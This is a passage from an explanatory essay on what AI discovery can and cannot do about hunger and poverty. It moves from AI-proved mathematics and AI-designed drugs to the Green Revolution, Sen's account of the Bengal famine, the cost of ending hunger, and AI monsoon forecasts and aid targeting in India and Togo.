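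Other proofs from 2026 rely on known techniques in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions deeply creative. In May an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called that result innovative, though mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. No person knows every branch of mathematics well enough to try all such combinations of technique and problem. If AI discovers things mainly by combining what is already known, it could still do a lot for medicine or farming, where useful results are scattered across millions of papers.

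### Counting the solved problems

Striking examples might mislead, so it helps to count how many problems on a list have been solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous problem of all.

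djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a general statement, and a fast machine might find one by searching, without any deep idea. Among the top 300 problems, however, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 78 counterexamples among 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, a similar share.

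Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and that roughly nine in ten went unsolved. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Someone who can recognise a correct answer can tolerate that many failures, because a failed proof harms nobody.

### Work without an answer key

AI does less well when answers are harder to check. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met that standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

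These were capable models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Scores are also rising quickly, as the leading models had managed just 65% in October.

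Relying on a first attempt matters less in mathematics, where a model can make a hundred attempts and use a checker to discard the bad ones. Research plans have no such checker, so the model has to judge the plan itself, and Epoch's results suggest that judgement is its weaker skill. This may improve with better training. OpenAI's strongest mathematical model was also unreleased, so Epoch's test is weak evidence of what that model could do.

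Even in mathematics, checking is incomplete. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the results in the October release had a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error, and none had been checked in Lean.

### Drugs that AI helped to design

Answers in medicine are harder to check than in mathematics but easier than in politics. Whether a drug helps patients is a factual question, but answering it takes years and requires volunteers. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit, and phase 3 trials test the benefit in hundreds or thousands of people.

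Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. With so few drugs, these rates are uncertain, but they fit the explanation that AI is good at designing molecules the body tolerates and has not yet been shown to be better at working out what causes a disease.

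The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues reported a phase 2 trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, in which 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than before, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 less. This is encouraging, but the trial was mainly a test of safety, and the margins of error for the two groups overlap. Insilico had found the molecule in about 18 months, but testing it in people had already taken more than three years, and phase 3 was still to come.

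In December 2025, Takeda announced that zasocitinib, its pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had succeeded in two larger, phase 3 trials with about 1,800 patients in total. Whether AI deserves the credit is debatable, since the drug's designers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics as well as machine learning. There have also been failures. Recursion used AI to pick an existing compound for a disease of blood vessels in the brain and tried it on 62 patients. Brain scans looked promising after a year, but later results did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

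So AI has sped up the search for drugs more than the trials, which fits one of Amodei's five limits, the speed of the outside world. None of these three drugs treats tuberculosis or malaria. Anyone can use OpenAI's theorems for free, but companies own new drugs and charge for them, and they choose diseases whose patients or insurers can pay.

### Tame and wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors at Berkeley, explained in 1973 why planners kept failing at problems that looked no harder than those engineers had solved. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* they called such problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. Their examples of the opposite, "tame" problems, include solving an equation and finding a checkmate in five moves. They listed ten features of wicked problems, of which these matter most here:

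- People can't define the problem without already favouring a solution. Rittel and Webber use poverty as an example. Someone who blames it on a weak economy will propose different remedies from someone who blames a lack of skills.
- Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently.
- No test settles whether a solution worked, because its effects continue for years and spread into other parts of life.
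- Every attempt counts. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it.

A failed land reform can ruin many farmers, unlike a failed proof. Proving a theorem also requires no one's permission. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work, but that didn't make the theorems any less true. Perhaps the only people who lost out were those like Moshkovitz, who had hoped to prove the conjecture herself. Land reform, however, has to take land from someone, and landowners can resist by voting, suing or paying for a coup.

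Rittel and Webber separate tame problems from wicked ones too sharply, because large parts of wicked problems are tame. Breeding wheat that survives drought is tame, and so is forecasting rain, since we soon see whether the forecast was right. Governments can also try a policy in some villages and not in others, which tests it even if it doesn't settle every argument. AI could therefore do a great deal about hunger without solving all of it. Inequality has fewer tame parts, because people disagree about how much of it is acceptable.

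### Could AI make agreement easier?

A defender of the discovery claim can reply that whether people consent depends on what they are offered. People often reject a proposal because it costs too much or leaves them worse off, and a cleverer proposal might avoid both problems. For example, the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and governments that would never have passed a high carbon tax now allow solar farms because the power is cheap.

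New rules can help as well. Many people are willing to give a kidney to a husband or wife whose body would reject it. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver designed a system in which such couples exchange donors, and computers now search for the best set of swaps. The swaps led to transplants that would not otherwise have happened, and left no patient worse off. Congress still had to pass a law in 2007 clarifying that a swap did not count as illegal payment for an organ. There may be many more bargains like this that nobody has thought of, and AI that can find unexpected proofs might be good at discovering them.

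AI might also help people agree on a text. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups in Britain discuss divisive political questions. A language model used their opinions to draft a statement for the whole group. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But participants only had to state a view, and none stood to lose property.

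Taiwan's land reform of 1953 is a closer parallel for inequality. The government made landlords sell most of their rented land to the tenants who farmed it, and paid them in bonds and shares of state companies. An AI adviser might propose this kind of inventive bargain, and it made the loss easier to bear. But the landlords had little choice, because the government had recently arrived from mainland China with its own army and owed them nothing. In countries where landowners sit in parliament, the same proposal would need their votes.

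## Hunger: the Green Revolution and the Bengal famine

Hunger looks like a more promising case for the discovery claim than land reform, because plant breeders have already reduced it once. From the 1960s, their new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests across much of Asia and Latin America, in what became known as the Green Revolution. New seeds could do much less about a famine like the one in 1943 in Bengal, then a province of British India. Millions of people starved there, although by the economist Amartya Sen's account food was not unusually scarce.

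### Short plants with heavy ears

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. When farmers gave them a lot of fertiliser, the ears grew heavy and the long stalks tended to topple over. In the 1950s breeders in Mexico began to develop wheat with short stems. These semi-dwarf plants put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves, and their stiff straw could hold up a heavy ear. Farmers could therefore raise yields by using much more fertiliser. The plants also needed reliable water to use the fertiliser, so yields rose fastest on irrigated land.

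Norman Borlaug, who led the work in Mexico, took seeds to India in 1963, and India released two of the varieties in 1965. By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of high-yielding wheat. By 1978 that area had roughly doubled, to two thirds of all their wheat land.

*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) traces this success to research on a new scale. Around 1960, India's national rice programme crossed at most a few dozen pairs of plants a year. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, funded by foundations and aid agencies, averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early days.

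The donors wanted to help newly independent countries, and the United States also feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism. The donors gave the seeds away, and farmers could save part of a harvest to plant, sell or share with neighbours. The varieties therefore spread even where governments were weak. A company that owned the varieties would have had reason to breed mainly for farmers who could pay.

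### What ten years' delay would have cost

Countries that took up the new seeds early may have grown richer for other reasons, such as better government. Gollin and colleagues got round this problem by using the release dates. Breeders released high-yielding varieties of different crops in different years, for reasons that had little to do with any one country's prospects. With data from 90 developing countries, the researchers worked in three steps:

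1. They compared crops within the same country and year. Sixteen crops had high-yielding varieties with a known release date, and nine minor crops, such as quinoa and taro, had none. A drought or a new road affects all of a country's crops, so it largely drops out of the comparison. Before a release, both groups followed the same trend. Ten years after it, the improved crops yielded 9% more than the comparison predicted, and after forty years 75% more.
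2. They weighted each crop's gain by its share of a country's food harvest in the early 1960s. For example, if a country got half its harvest from a crop that gained 80% and half from one that gained 10%, its predicted gain was 45%. In the average country the predicted gain by 2010 was 44%.
3. They checked whether countries with larger predicted gains went on to have higher incomes, fewer births and fewer deaths.

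On these estimates, a Green Revolution that came ten years later would have left income per head in the developing world 17% lower in 2010, a loss of $1,273 per person. The total loss up to that year would have been about $83 trillion, roughly one year of world output at the time the study appeared. The effect is larger than extra grain alone can explain because farms also needed fewer workers, so people moved into more productive jobs, and families had fewer children, which left a larger share of the population of working age. Infant mortality also fell.

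Marginal Revolution's *Give Thanks to the Green Revolution* (2021), a post on an economics blog, uses this estimate to argue that growth is a moral imperative and that the world is suffering a similar delay now. The estimate supports the first premise of the delay claim, that people can lose a great deal when a good technology comes late. But dwarf wheat carried no risk of killing everyone, so we can't infer from its history whether to accept a delay that makes a dangerous technology safer. Dwarf wheat was also a narrow technology, and breeders developed it without anything like AGI.

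Gollin and colleagues also estimate, with less confidence, that incomes in the developing world might be half what they are if the Green Revolution had never happened. This larger estimate assumes that no company or national laboratory would have bred similar plants later, an assumption they find somewhat implausible.

Delay would also have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010, because families would have stayed larger. These extra lives count in favour of the delay on the impersonal view, provided they would have been worth living, but not on the person-affecting view. The harm of delay is therefore harder to calculate than the income figures suggest.

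### Why much of Africa gained late

Scientists in North America, Europe and Japan had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades before the Green Revolution, so breeders could start from the best plants this work had produced and already knew where to look for useful genes. They had much less research to build on for cassava, sweet potato, millet and sorghum, on which many Africans depend. High-yielding millet and sorghum hardly appeared until the 1980s and brought only modest gains. Most improved root crops came even later.

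In today's least developed countries, a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have cost $392 per person, less than a third of the average for the developing world. This is partly because the average includes countries such as South Korea and Chile, which later grew fairly rich. A prioritarian would also give more weight to each dollar lost in the poorest countries.

African farmers gained less from the Green Revolution because earlier researchers had mostly studied crops grown elsewhere, not because anyone withheld the seeds. AI could repeat this pattern because it learns from existing research, which covers wheat far more than millet. It could also break the pattern by making research so cheap that breeders no longer have to choose between crops. That would be the best route to the second Green Revolution that Amodei hopes for.

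### A labourer's wage and the price of rice

Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* puts the deaths in Bengal at two to three million. The official Famine Inquiry Commission blamed a serious shortage of rice. A cyclone and floods had damaged the main crop in late 1942, and Japan had conquered Burma, which used to sell rice to Bengal.

Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, tested this explanation against the commission's data. He found that the supply of rice in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After adding wheat and making a generous allowance for population growth, he calculated that Bengal had about 9% more food per head in 1943 than in 1941. Supply was poor in 1941, but this helps his argument, because the smaller supply did not lead to mass starvation.

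In Sen's explanation, people starve when they lose their entitlement to food. He uses "entitlement" to mean the food a person can get by growing it, working for it, buying it or being given it, not the food they deserve.

Suppose a farm labourer earns 10 rupees a month and spends it all on rice, which costs 10 rupees a maund (about 82 pounds). He can buy 2.7 pounds a day. A pound a day is about the minimum for a grown man, so he can feed himself, his wife and a child. Then the price triples to 30 rupees while his wage stays the same. He can now buy only 0.9 pounds a day, too little even for himself, although there may be as much rice in the province as before.

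A sharecropper on the same land, who receives half the crop for his work, still has rice. *Poverty and Famines*, a London Review of Books review of Sen's book, contrasts him with the labourer and adds that fishermen and barbers are in the labourer's position because they too must trade for their food.

The prices in the example are realistic. Cormac Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, reports that rice cost 10 rupees a maund in Calcutta in November 1942 and twice that five months later. In the autumn of 1943 it reached 80 rupees in parts of eastern Bengal. Sen's figures for farm wages across the province show the effect on labourers. He compares each year's wages with the prices people faced when they spent them, and sets 1939–40 at 100.

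| Year of the wage | Farm wage | Price of food grains | Food a day's wage would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1940–41 | 110 | 109 | 101 |
| 1941–42 | 115 | 160 | 72 |
| 1942–43 | 125 | 385 | 32 |
| April–September 1943 | 130 | 385 | 34 |

Wages rose by about a quarter while food prices almost quadrupled, so a day's work bought only a third as much food.

Sen blames the price rise mainly on demand. The government was spending heavily on the war and creating money to pay for it. It also bought rice in the countryside to feed Calcutta, whose workers it needed for war production. Schemes run by employers and the state guaranteed food to more than a million employees and their dependants. Traders and frightened families hoarded rice as well. Sen calls the result a "boom famine", in which people whose incomes rose with the war economy outbid people whose incomes did not.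 Most of those who starved on the streets of Calcutta had walked there from the villages.

### How bad was the harvest?

Sen's supply figures are the most disputed part of his argument. The economist Peter Bowbrick objects in *Professor Sen's version* that they come from crop forecasts. Officials estimated the planted area and probable yield while the rice was still growing, so they could not have fully allowed for later damage.

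Sen and the historian Mark Tauger argued about this in the letters pages of the New York Review of Books in 2011. Tauger cited research on brown spot, a fungus that attacked the rice in late 1942. At two research stations hundreds of miles apart, none of the fifteen winter varieties could resist it, and yields often fell to a tenth of the previous year's. The weather had also favoured the disease across Bengal. Sen answered that two stations could not represent 27 districts, and that he had used the commission's corrected figures and other sources.

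Tauger then pointed out that the commission had corrected the area under rice but multiplied it by the same forecast yields. Sen replied that the commission knew about the cyclone and the disease when it reported in 1945, and still thought the crop was not as bad as the 1941 crop, which had fed Bengal. Tauger is more convincing on how officials made the figures, but Sen is right that data from two stations can't establish the size of the whole harvest, and the dispute is unlikely to be settled now.

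Ó Gráda nevertheless has good evidence that there was a real shortage. Officials insisted that Bengal had enough rice and that hoarders were hiding it. After a search of the countryside, they sent 2,850 officers to do the same at 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah in August 1943, and found almost no surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 concerned rice. One merchant and politician put the shortfall at a million tons, perhaps a ninth of a normal crop, and Bengal could barely feed itself even in normal years.

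This weakens Sen's claim that food was not unusually scarce, and it weakens the idea that speculators caused the famine even more. His account of who starved holds up better. The cyclone and the fungus did most of their damage in western Bengal, while nearly two thirds of the extra deaths were in the east, which usually had to buy rice from elsewhere. Sen also says that falls in supply were very important in other famines, such as those in Ethiopia and the Sahel in the 1970s, but that even then the total food supply can't explain why some people starve while others eat well.

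### What kept food out of Bengal

Other parts of India had rice. In June 1943 a maund cost 30.5 rupees in one Bengal market and 6.25 rupees in Sind, on the other side of the country. Ordinarily traders would have bought in Sind and sold in Bengal until prices converged, but war had disrupted transport and the neighbouring province of Bihar had banned food exports. The government in Delhi had planned for other provinces to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice in a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. Officials had also seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, in case Japanese troops landed and used them. This ruined many fishermen and made rice more expensive to move.

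By mid-July the viceroy was urgently asking London for food. The war cabinet offered a token shipment of wheat and some Iraqi barley, and in September it decided it could not spare ships for grain before the next harvest. Ó Gráda concludes that the famine was "the product of wartime priorities".

Better technology would have helped at two points. A rice variety that resisted brown spot would have saved much of the crop, and only a few years later, in 1948, breeders in Mexico released a wheat that resisted another fungus, leaf rust. Better monitoring would have given an earlier warning, since the authorities did not recognise the effect of the disease until about April 1943. By the summer, however, ministers in London knew that people were starving and chose to use the ships for the war. Bengalis had no vote on the war cabinet, and Sen argues that famines are unlikely in democracies because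 a free press and the threat of losing an election force governments to act.

### Hunger in 2025

About 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, 43 million fewer than in 2022. These figures come from WHO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026), which summarizes the July 2026 edition of an annual hunger report by five UN agencies. *Global hunger remains stubbornly high as another food price crisis looms* (2026), by the expert panel IPES-Food, points out that the 2025 total was still 61 million higher than in 2019.

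About 309 million hungry people live in Africa, a fifth of the population there, and 292 million live in Asia. Asia's rice and wheat farmers were among the main beneficiaries of the Green Revolution, so even a very successful farming technology can leave hundreds of millions of people hungry.

UN agencies expect 510 to 520 million people to be hungry in 2030. They had projected 503 million before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, so the conflict accounts for at most 17 million of the total. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2026) warns that the current projection may be too low because it does not fully account for aid cuts or a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts harvests.

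The conflict affects people far away by raising the prices of energy and fertiliser. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, and the high-yielding varieties of the Green Revolution depend on that fertiliser. These varieties made harvests larger but also more vulnerable to wars in gas-producing regions. Researchers could reduce the dependence on fertiliser, for example by breeding cereals that need less nitrogen.

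War also causes hunger directly. Africanews (2025) reports that the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, told the Security Council that food "has become a weapon" and that armed conflict and violence were the leading causes of food insecurity in most of the world's hunger hotspots. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's emergency food agency, described simultaneous famines in Gaza and parts of Sudan. WFP (2025) expected 318 million people to face crisis levels of hunger or worse in 2026. This figure measures acute need, while the 645 million estimates longer-term undernourishment. The two overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

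The agency planned to reach only 110 million of these people for $13 billion, or about $118 each, and expected to receive close to half of the money. The obstacle here is paying for a known remedy, the second of the four steps in solving a problem.

Many people who get enough calories still can't afford to eat well. Adjusted for price differences between countries, the average cost of a healthy diet rose from $2.94 per person per day in 2017 to $4.28 in 2025. About 2.69 billion people could not afford one that year, including two thirds of Africans.

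### What ending hunger would cost

The UN often cites $93 billion a year as the cost of ending hunger by 2030. The estimate comes from *Ending Hunger by 2030*, a May 2024 policy brief by von Braun, Chichaibelu and colleagues. They ranked measures by cost per person lifted out of hunger, then added up their costs, starting with the cheapest.

| Goal | Extra spending needed per year |
|---|---|
| 500 million people out of hunger by 2030 | $27 billion |
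| 700 million people out of hunger by 2030 | $93 billion |
| 500 million people out of hunger by 2040 | $10 billion |
| 700 million people out of hunger by 2040 | $21 billion |

Lifting the first 500 million people out of hunger by 2030 costs an average of $54 per person per year, and the next 200 million cost about $330 each. A later deadline is much cheaper because slower measures have time to work. Agricultural research costs $18 a year for each person it lifts out of hunger, and small irrigation schemes in Africa cost $23, compared with $56 for humanitarian aid and $119 for new welfare programmes.

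These figures support the discovery claim for farming, since research is among the cheapest remedies. They also show that delay raises the cost of reducing hunger, apart from any wait for inventions. A similar calculation in 2020 put the cost of lifting 700 million people out of hunger by 2030 at $30 billion a year. By 2024, with less time left for the cheap, slow measures, the estimate had tripled.

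UN News' *Ending world hunger costs less than 1% of military spending* (2025) understates the cost of ending hunger relative to military spending. It compares one year's cost with ten years of military budgets, which totaled $21.9 trillion. Compared fairly, year to year, the cost is about 4% of military spending, which is still modest.

Other estimates vary widely. *Big costs, bigger rewards* (Malhotra, 2021) reports $33 billion a year, of which donors would pay $14 billion. *Modelling the additional investment needed to end hunger* (El Harty and Smaller, 2024) compared eight studies and found totals from $86 billion to more than $4 trillion. The totals differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions, and those in the trillions include wider goals, such as transforming the whole food system.

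Even when donors give money, it may not buy food. Von Braun and colleagues cite an estimate that only 35 to 40 cents of each tax dollar spent on American food aid reach people in need. More of the money goes to shipping and handling than to food, partly because cargo preference laws reserve much of the freight for American ships. People already know how to improve this without a superintelligence, but Congress would have to change the law over the objections of the shipping companies that gain from it.

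### How far cheap food could go

Technology might weaken such political obstacles by making food very cheap. If rice had started at 1 rupee a maund, the labourer in Bengal could still have bought more than three maunds a month after the price tripled, which is more than his family could eat. Cheaper food might also win over voters who would refuse to spend $119 a year on feeding a stranger but would agree to $20, much as governments that rejected carbon taxes accepted cheap solar power. The Green Revolution seems to have made food cheaper. Gollin and colleagues found, in a limited sample, that a crop's price fell relative to other crops' prices after its first high-yielding variety came out.

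This is a good argument, but much of the price of food is added after it leaves the farm, in processing, transport and trade. UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) puts that share at 70 to 75%. If farmers could grow everything at half the cost and shops passed on the whole saving, customers would pay only 12.5 to 15% less. Starchy staples such as rice and maize provide half the calories in a healthy diet but only about a sixth of its cost, so another large increase in grain yields would do little to make that diet affordable. It would do more for the very poorest, who live mainly on staples and often buy them near the farm.

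AI might also cut the other costs, for example by planning deliveries better or designing cheaper cold stores. But customers would benefit only if companies passed on the savings. Raj Patel of IPES-Food thinks a few powerful traders, processors and retailers set prices and keep the profits. If he is right, they could keep much of the savings unless governments forced them to compete.

Cheap food can also hurt poor people who sell it. Many of the world's hungry people are farmers, and a millet farmer whose yields stay the same loses income when imported rice gets cheaper. This is another reason it matters which crops researchers improve.

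Better technology could therefore remove much of the hunger that comes from low yields, plant disease and bad weather, and AI forecasts can already help farmers decide when to plant. Hunger that comes from low income is harder to solve with technology. New inventions reduce it if they raise what poor people earn or lower what they pay for food, but they could make it worse if machines replaced farm labourers, putting them in the same position as the labourer in Bengal. Governments can also give people money or food directly, and AI can help find those who need it most. IPES-Food credits Brazil with eradicating hunger through cash transfers, free school meals, public food provision and government purchases from family farms. These programmes required no scientific discovery, but they did need governments willing to pay for them.

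Cheap food helps people least when an army is trying to starve them. Prices in a besieged town depend on what soldiers let through the checkpoints, however cheap food is elsewhere. Drones might carry in some supplies, but the army could shoot them down. Feeding everyone in the town takes a ceasefire, or enough pressure on the army to let food trucks in.

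## Field tests of AI in India, Togo and Kenya

Governments already use AI against hunger and poverty in places where no army obstructs them. India has used it to tell farmers when the rains will start, and Togo has used it to decide who should receive emergency cash. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser. The Indian and Togolese systems were narrow AI and the Kenyan one was a chatbot from 2023, so they offer little evidence of what a superintelligence could invent, but better evidence of how an invention reaches poor people and which people it misses.

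### Choosing a monsoon forecast

Farmers who rely on rain have to guess when the monsoon's lasting rains will begin. Crops sown just after that get the longest season, but seeds sown after an early shower may die in the dry spell that follows. The India Meteorological Department forecasts weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that this date is only weakly correlated with the start of the rains elsewhere. Public forecasts of the monsoon's progress across the rest of the country covered only the next one to three days.

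In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks before the rains. AI weather models learn patterns from decades of past weather, whereas older models solve the equations of physics on a supercomputer. Some of the AI models can run on a desktop computer, and several are free to use.

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, compared six AI models with a leading physics-based one on this task. They started each model from the weather on past dates, beginning in May of each year, and checked its forecasts against rain gauges. They tested some models on years as far back as 1965, to include years that most of them had not seen in training. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models came about two days closer to the true date than the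 historical average did. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than the average.

The researchers then ruled out four of the six AI models. They could not run one in real time, and another had too little skill beyond two weeks. A third sometimes predicted a summer with no monsoon at all, and the fourth needed about a hundred times as much computing as the others. That left Google's NeuralGCM and the AIFS model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Masiwal and colleagues found no model that was best in every region and on every measure, and practical constraints decided much of the choice. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the work, made a stronger claim in its announcement, describing the two chosen models as consistently better than their rivals.

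### A model of what farmers already expect

The historical average is too easy to beat, because no farmer still expects the average date once it has passed without rain. Aitken and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of a farmer who knows the local history and can see that the rains have not come. In one region, past years alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they have not started by that day, the model raises the chance to 42%. The two figures imply that the rains are still to come on 26 June in only about a fifth of years, and the calculation looks only at those years:

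chance of a start next week, given none so far = 0.09 ÷ 0.215 ≈ 0.42

More than a week ahead, the AI models on their own did not reliably beat this imaginary farmer. A real farmer who trusted them over his own judgement might have done worse. The researchers got a better forecast by blending the two. For each square on a map of India, they fed three kinds of number into a regression:

- the imaginary farmer's probability for each of the next four weeks
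- the wettest five days in each AI model's forecast, which might mark the start of the season
- the driest ten days in each AI model's forecast, which might mean a false start

The regression combines these into a new probability for each week, using the weights that best fitted past seasons. A wet spell in the AI forecast counts for more at a time of year when the lasting rains are likely, and the AI forecast can count for less in later weeks. Aitken and colleagues scored the blend by the squared gap between each probability and what happened. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blend's score one week ahead was about 15% better than the imaginary farmer's. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted to four weeks.

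Farmers received probabilities because the right decision depends on circumstances a forecaster doesn't know. A 30% chance of a false start may be too risky for a family that would go hungry if the crop failed, but acceptable for one that also earns a wage outside farming.

The 2025 monsoon was difficult to forecast. It reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and press reports led people to expect early rain everywhere. Five days later the monsoon stalled for more than two weeks. The blended forecast predicted the pause, and according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), no other forecast warned farmers of it.

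Some messages came too late. The forecasts covered 28 squares, each roughly 200 kilometres across. In seven of them, the rains had started, by the definition that matters for crops, before the ministry sent anything. In five more, it sent a forecast one to three days after the rains started.

### What Indian farmers did with forecasts

The best evidence that farmers act on such forecasts comes from an earlier trial with a different forecast. The economists Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues studied about 250 villages in Telangana, gave the forecast to a random selection of them, and compared farmers' decisions with their earlier expectations. Farmers who had expected a shorter season than the forecast predicted planted more land, added new crops and spent 34% more before the harvest. Those who had expected a longer season did the opposite. The Innovation Commission also reports a 7% rise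 in food consumption.

A farmer who plants less after an unfavorable forecast may be making a good decision, because he can take a job in the city before spending his savings on seed. Aitken and colleagues therefore think researchers should measure whether farmers change their decisions. One season's harvest can be misleading, since a careful farmer may accept a lower average yield to reduce his risk of ruin.

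The evidence on the 2025 messages is thin by that standard. The government's call centres surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar by telephone, and 31 to 52% said they had adjusted their planting, according to *How AI is Transforming Indian Farms*, a report on the minister's answer to parliament. The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers change their plans every year anyway. Some may also have reported a change to please a caller from the government that sent the forecast.

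A better-designed experiment took place in the state of Odisha. According to *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a registry entry by PxD, the non-profit that designed the messages, farmers in 57 randomly chosen blocks (sub-districts) received voice calls as well as texts, while those in 61 others received only texts. The researchers surveyed about a thousand farmers in each group. The comparison can measure what a call adds to a text, but not the value of the forecast itself. The entry lists the experiment as complete but gives no results.

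In 2026 India replaced the Chicago system with its own. Rediff (2026) reports that the new model covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one territory, with a margin of error of about four days. The blocks are far smaller than the squares used in 2025, so a forecast can better match conditions on a particular farm. But *Monsoon 2026 report card* (Dayanidhi, 2026) reports that the rains that followed were 12% below normal, mainly because of El Niño. A forecast of the starting date doesn't tell a farmer how much rain will follow, so a farmer who sowed on the right day could still have lost the crop.

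Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the 2026 forecasts. A minister told parliament in July that the government had not specifically assessed AI's impact on farming, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). By then AI weather advisories had reached about 52.8 million farmers.

Even so, the money was probably well spent. The 2025 programme cost about 2.7 cents per farmer, or roughly $1 million in total. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics who helps to run the Chicago initiative, thinks it probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar spent. His estimate seems high but is plausible, because at that cost it requires an average gain of only about $2.70 per farmer. Four randomised trials of other weather forecasts found gains of $5 to $141. But farmers in a trial in Maharashtra changed nothing. They were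 receiving up to a hundred messages a month, including prices and crop advice, and may not have noticed the forecasts among them.

AI helped most with the first of the four steps, discovery, because nobody had been able to give farmers a local forecast so far ahead. It also made the second step, payment, almost trivial. Someone other than the farmers still had to pay, because farmers share forecasts with their neighbours and a company would therefore struggle to sell them. The ministry sent the messages, and the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates supported the research.

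Delivery depended on things India already had, including more than a century of rain-gauge records and a government register of over 100 million farmers' phone numbers. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes how the state is now adding voice notes and pictures for people who can't read. The service should be easier to keep in place than most anti-poverty policies, because giving farmers weather information leaves hardly anyone worse off.

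The benefits go first to people with land, because the ministry drew mainly on the list of a scheme that supports landholding farmers. Landless labourers, who were among the first to lose their entitlement to food in Bengal, gain only if a better forecast leads someone to hire them or makes food cheaper.

### How Togo chose whom to pay

In 2020, COVID-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working in Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people. The government wanted to give cash to those who needed it, but it had no record of who was poor. The last census dated from 2011 and did not record wealth.

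The government began in April with a voter roll from 2019, on which people had stated their occupations. Its programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language), paid informal workers in and around Lomé, the capital. Women received $22.50 a month and men $20, for three months, and about 510,000 people benefited. Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to extend the scheme to the rural poor, but had enough money for only 29% of people in the areas they chose. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, explain how they helped to pick the recipients:

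1. They took estimates of wealth for every square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres, which other researchers had made by applying machine learning to satellite images. Averaging these gave a ranking of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts, and the programme went to the poorest 100.
2. They surveyed 8,915 phone users in those areas about their belongings and living conditions, and estimated from the answers how poor each one was.
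3. They matched the answers to the same people's phone records and trained an algorithm to recognise the patterns of use that go with poverty. The algorithm could then estimate the poverty of every other subscriber.
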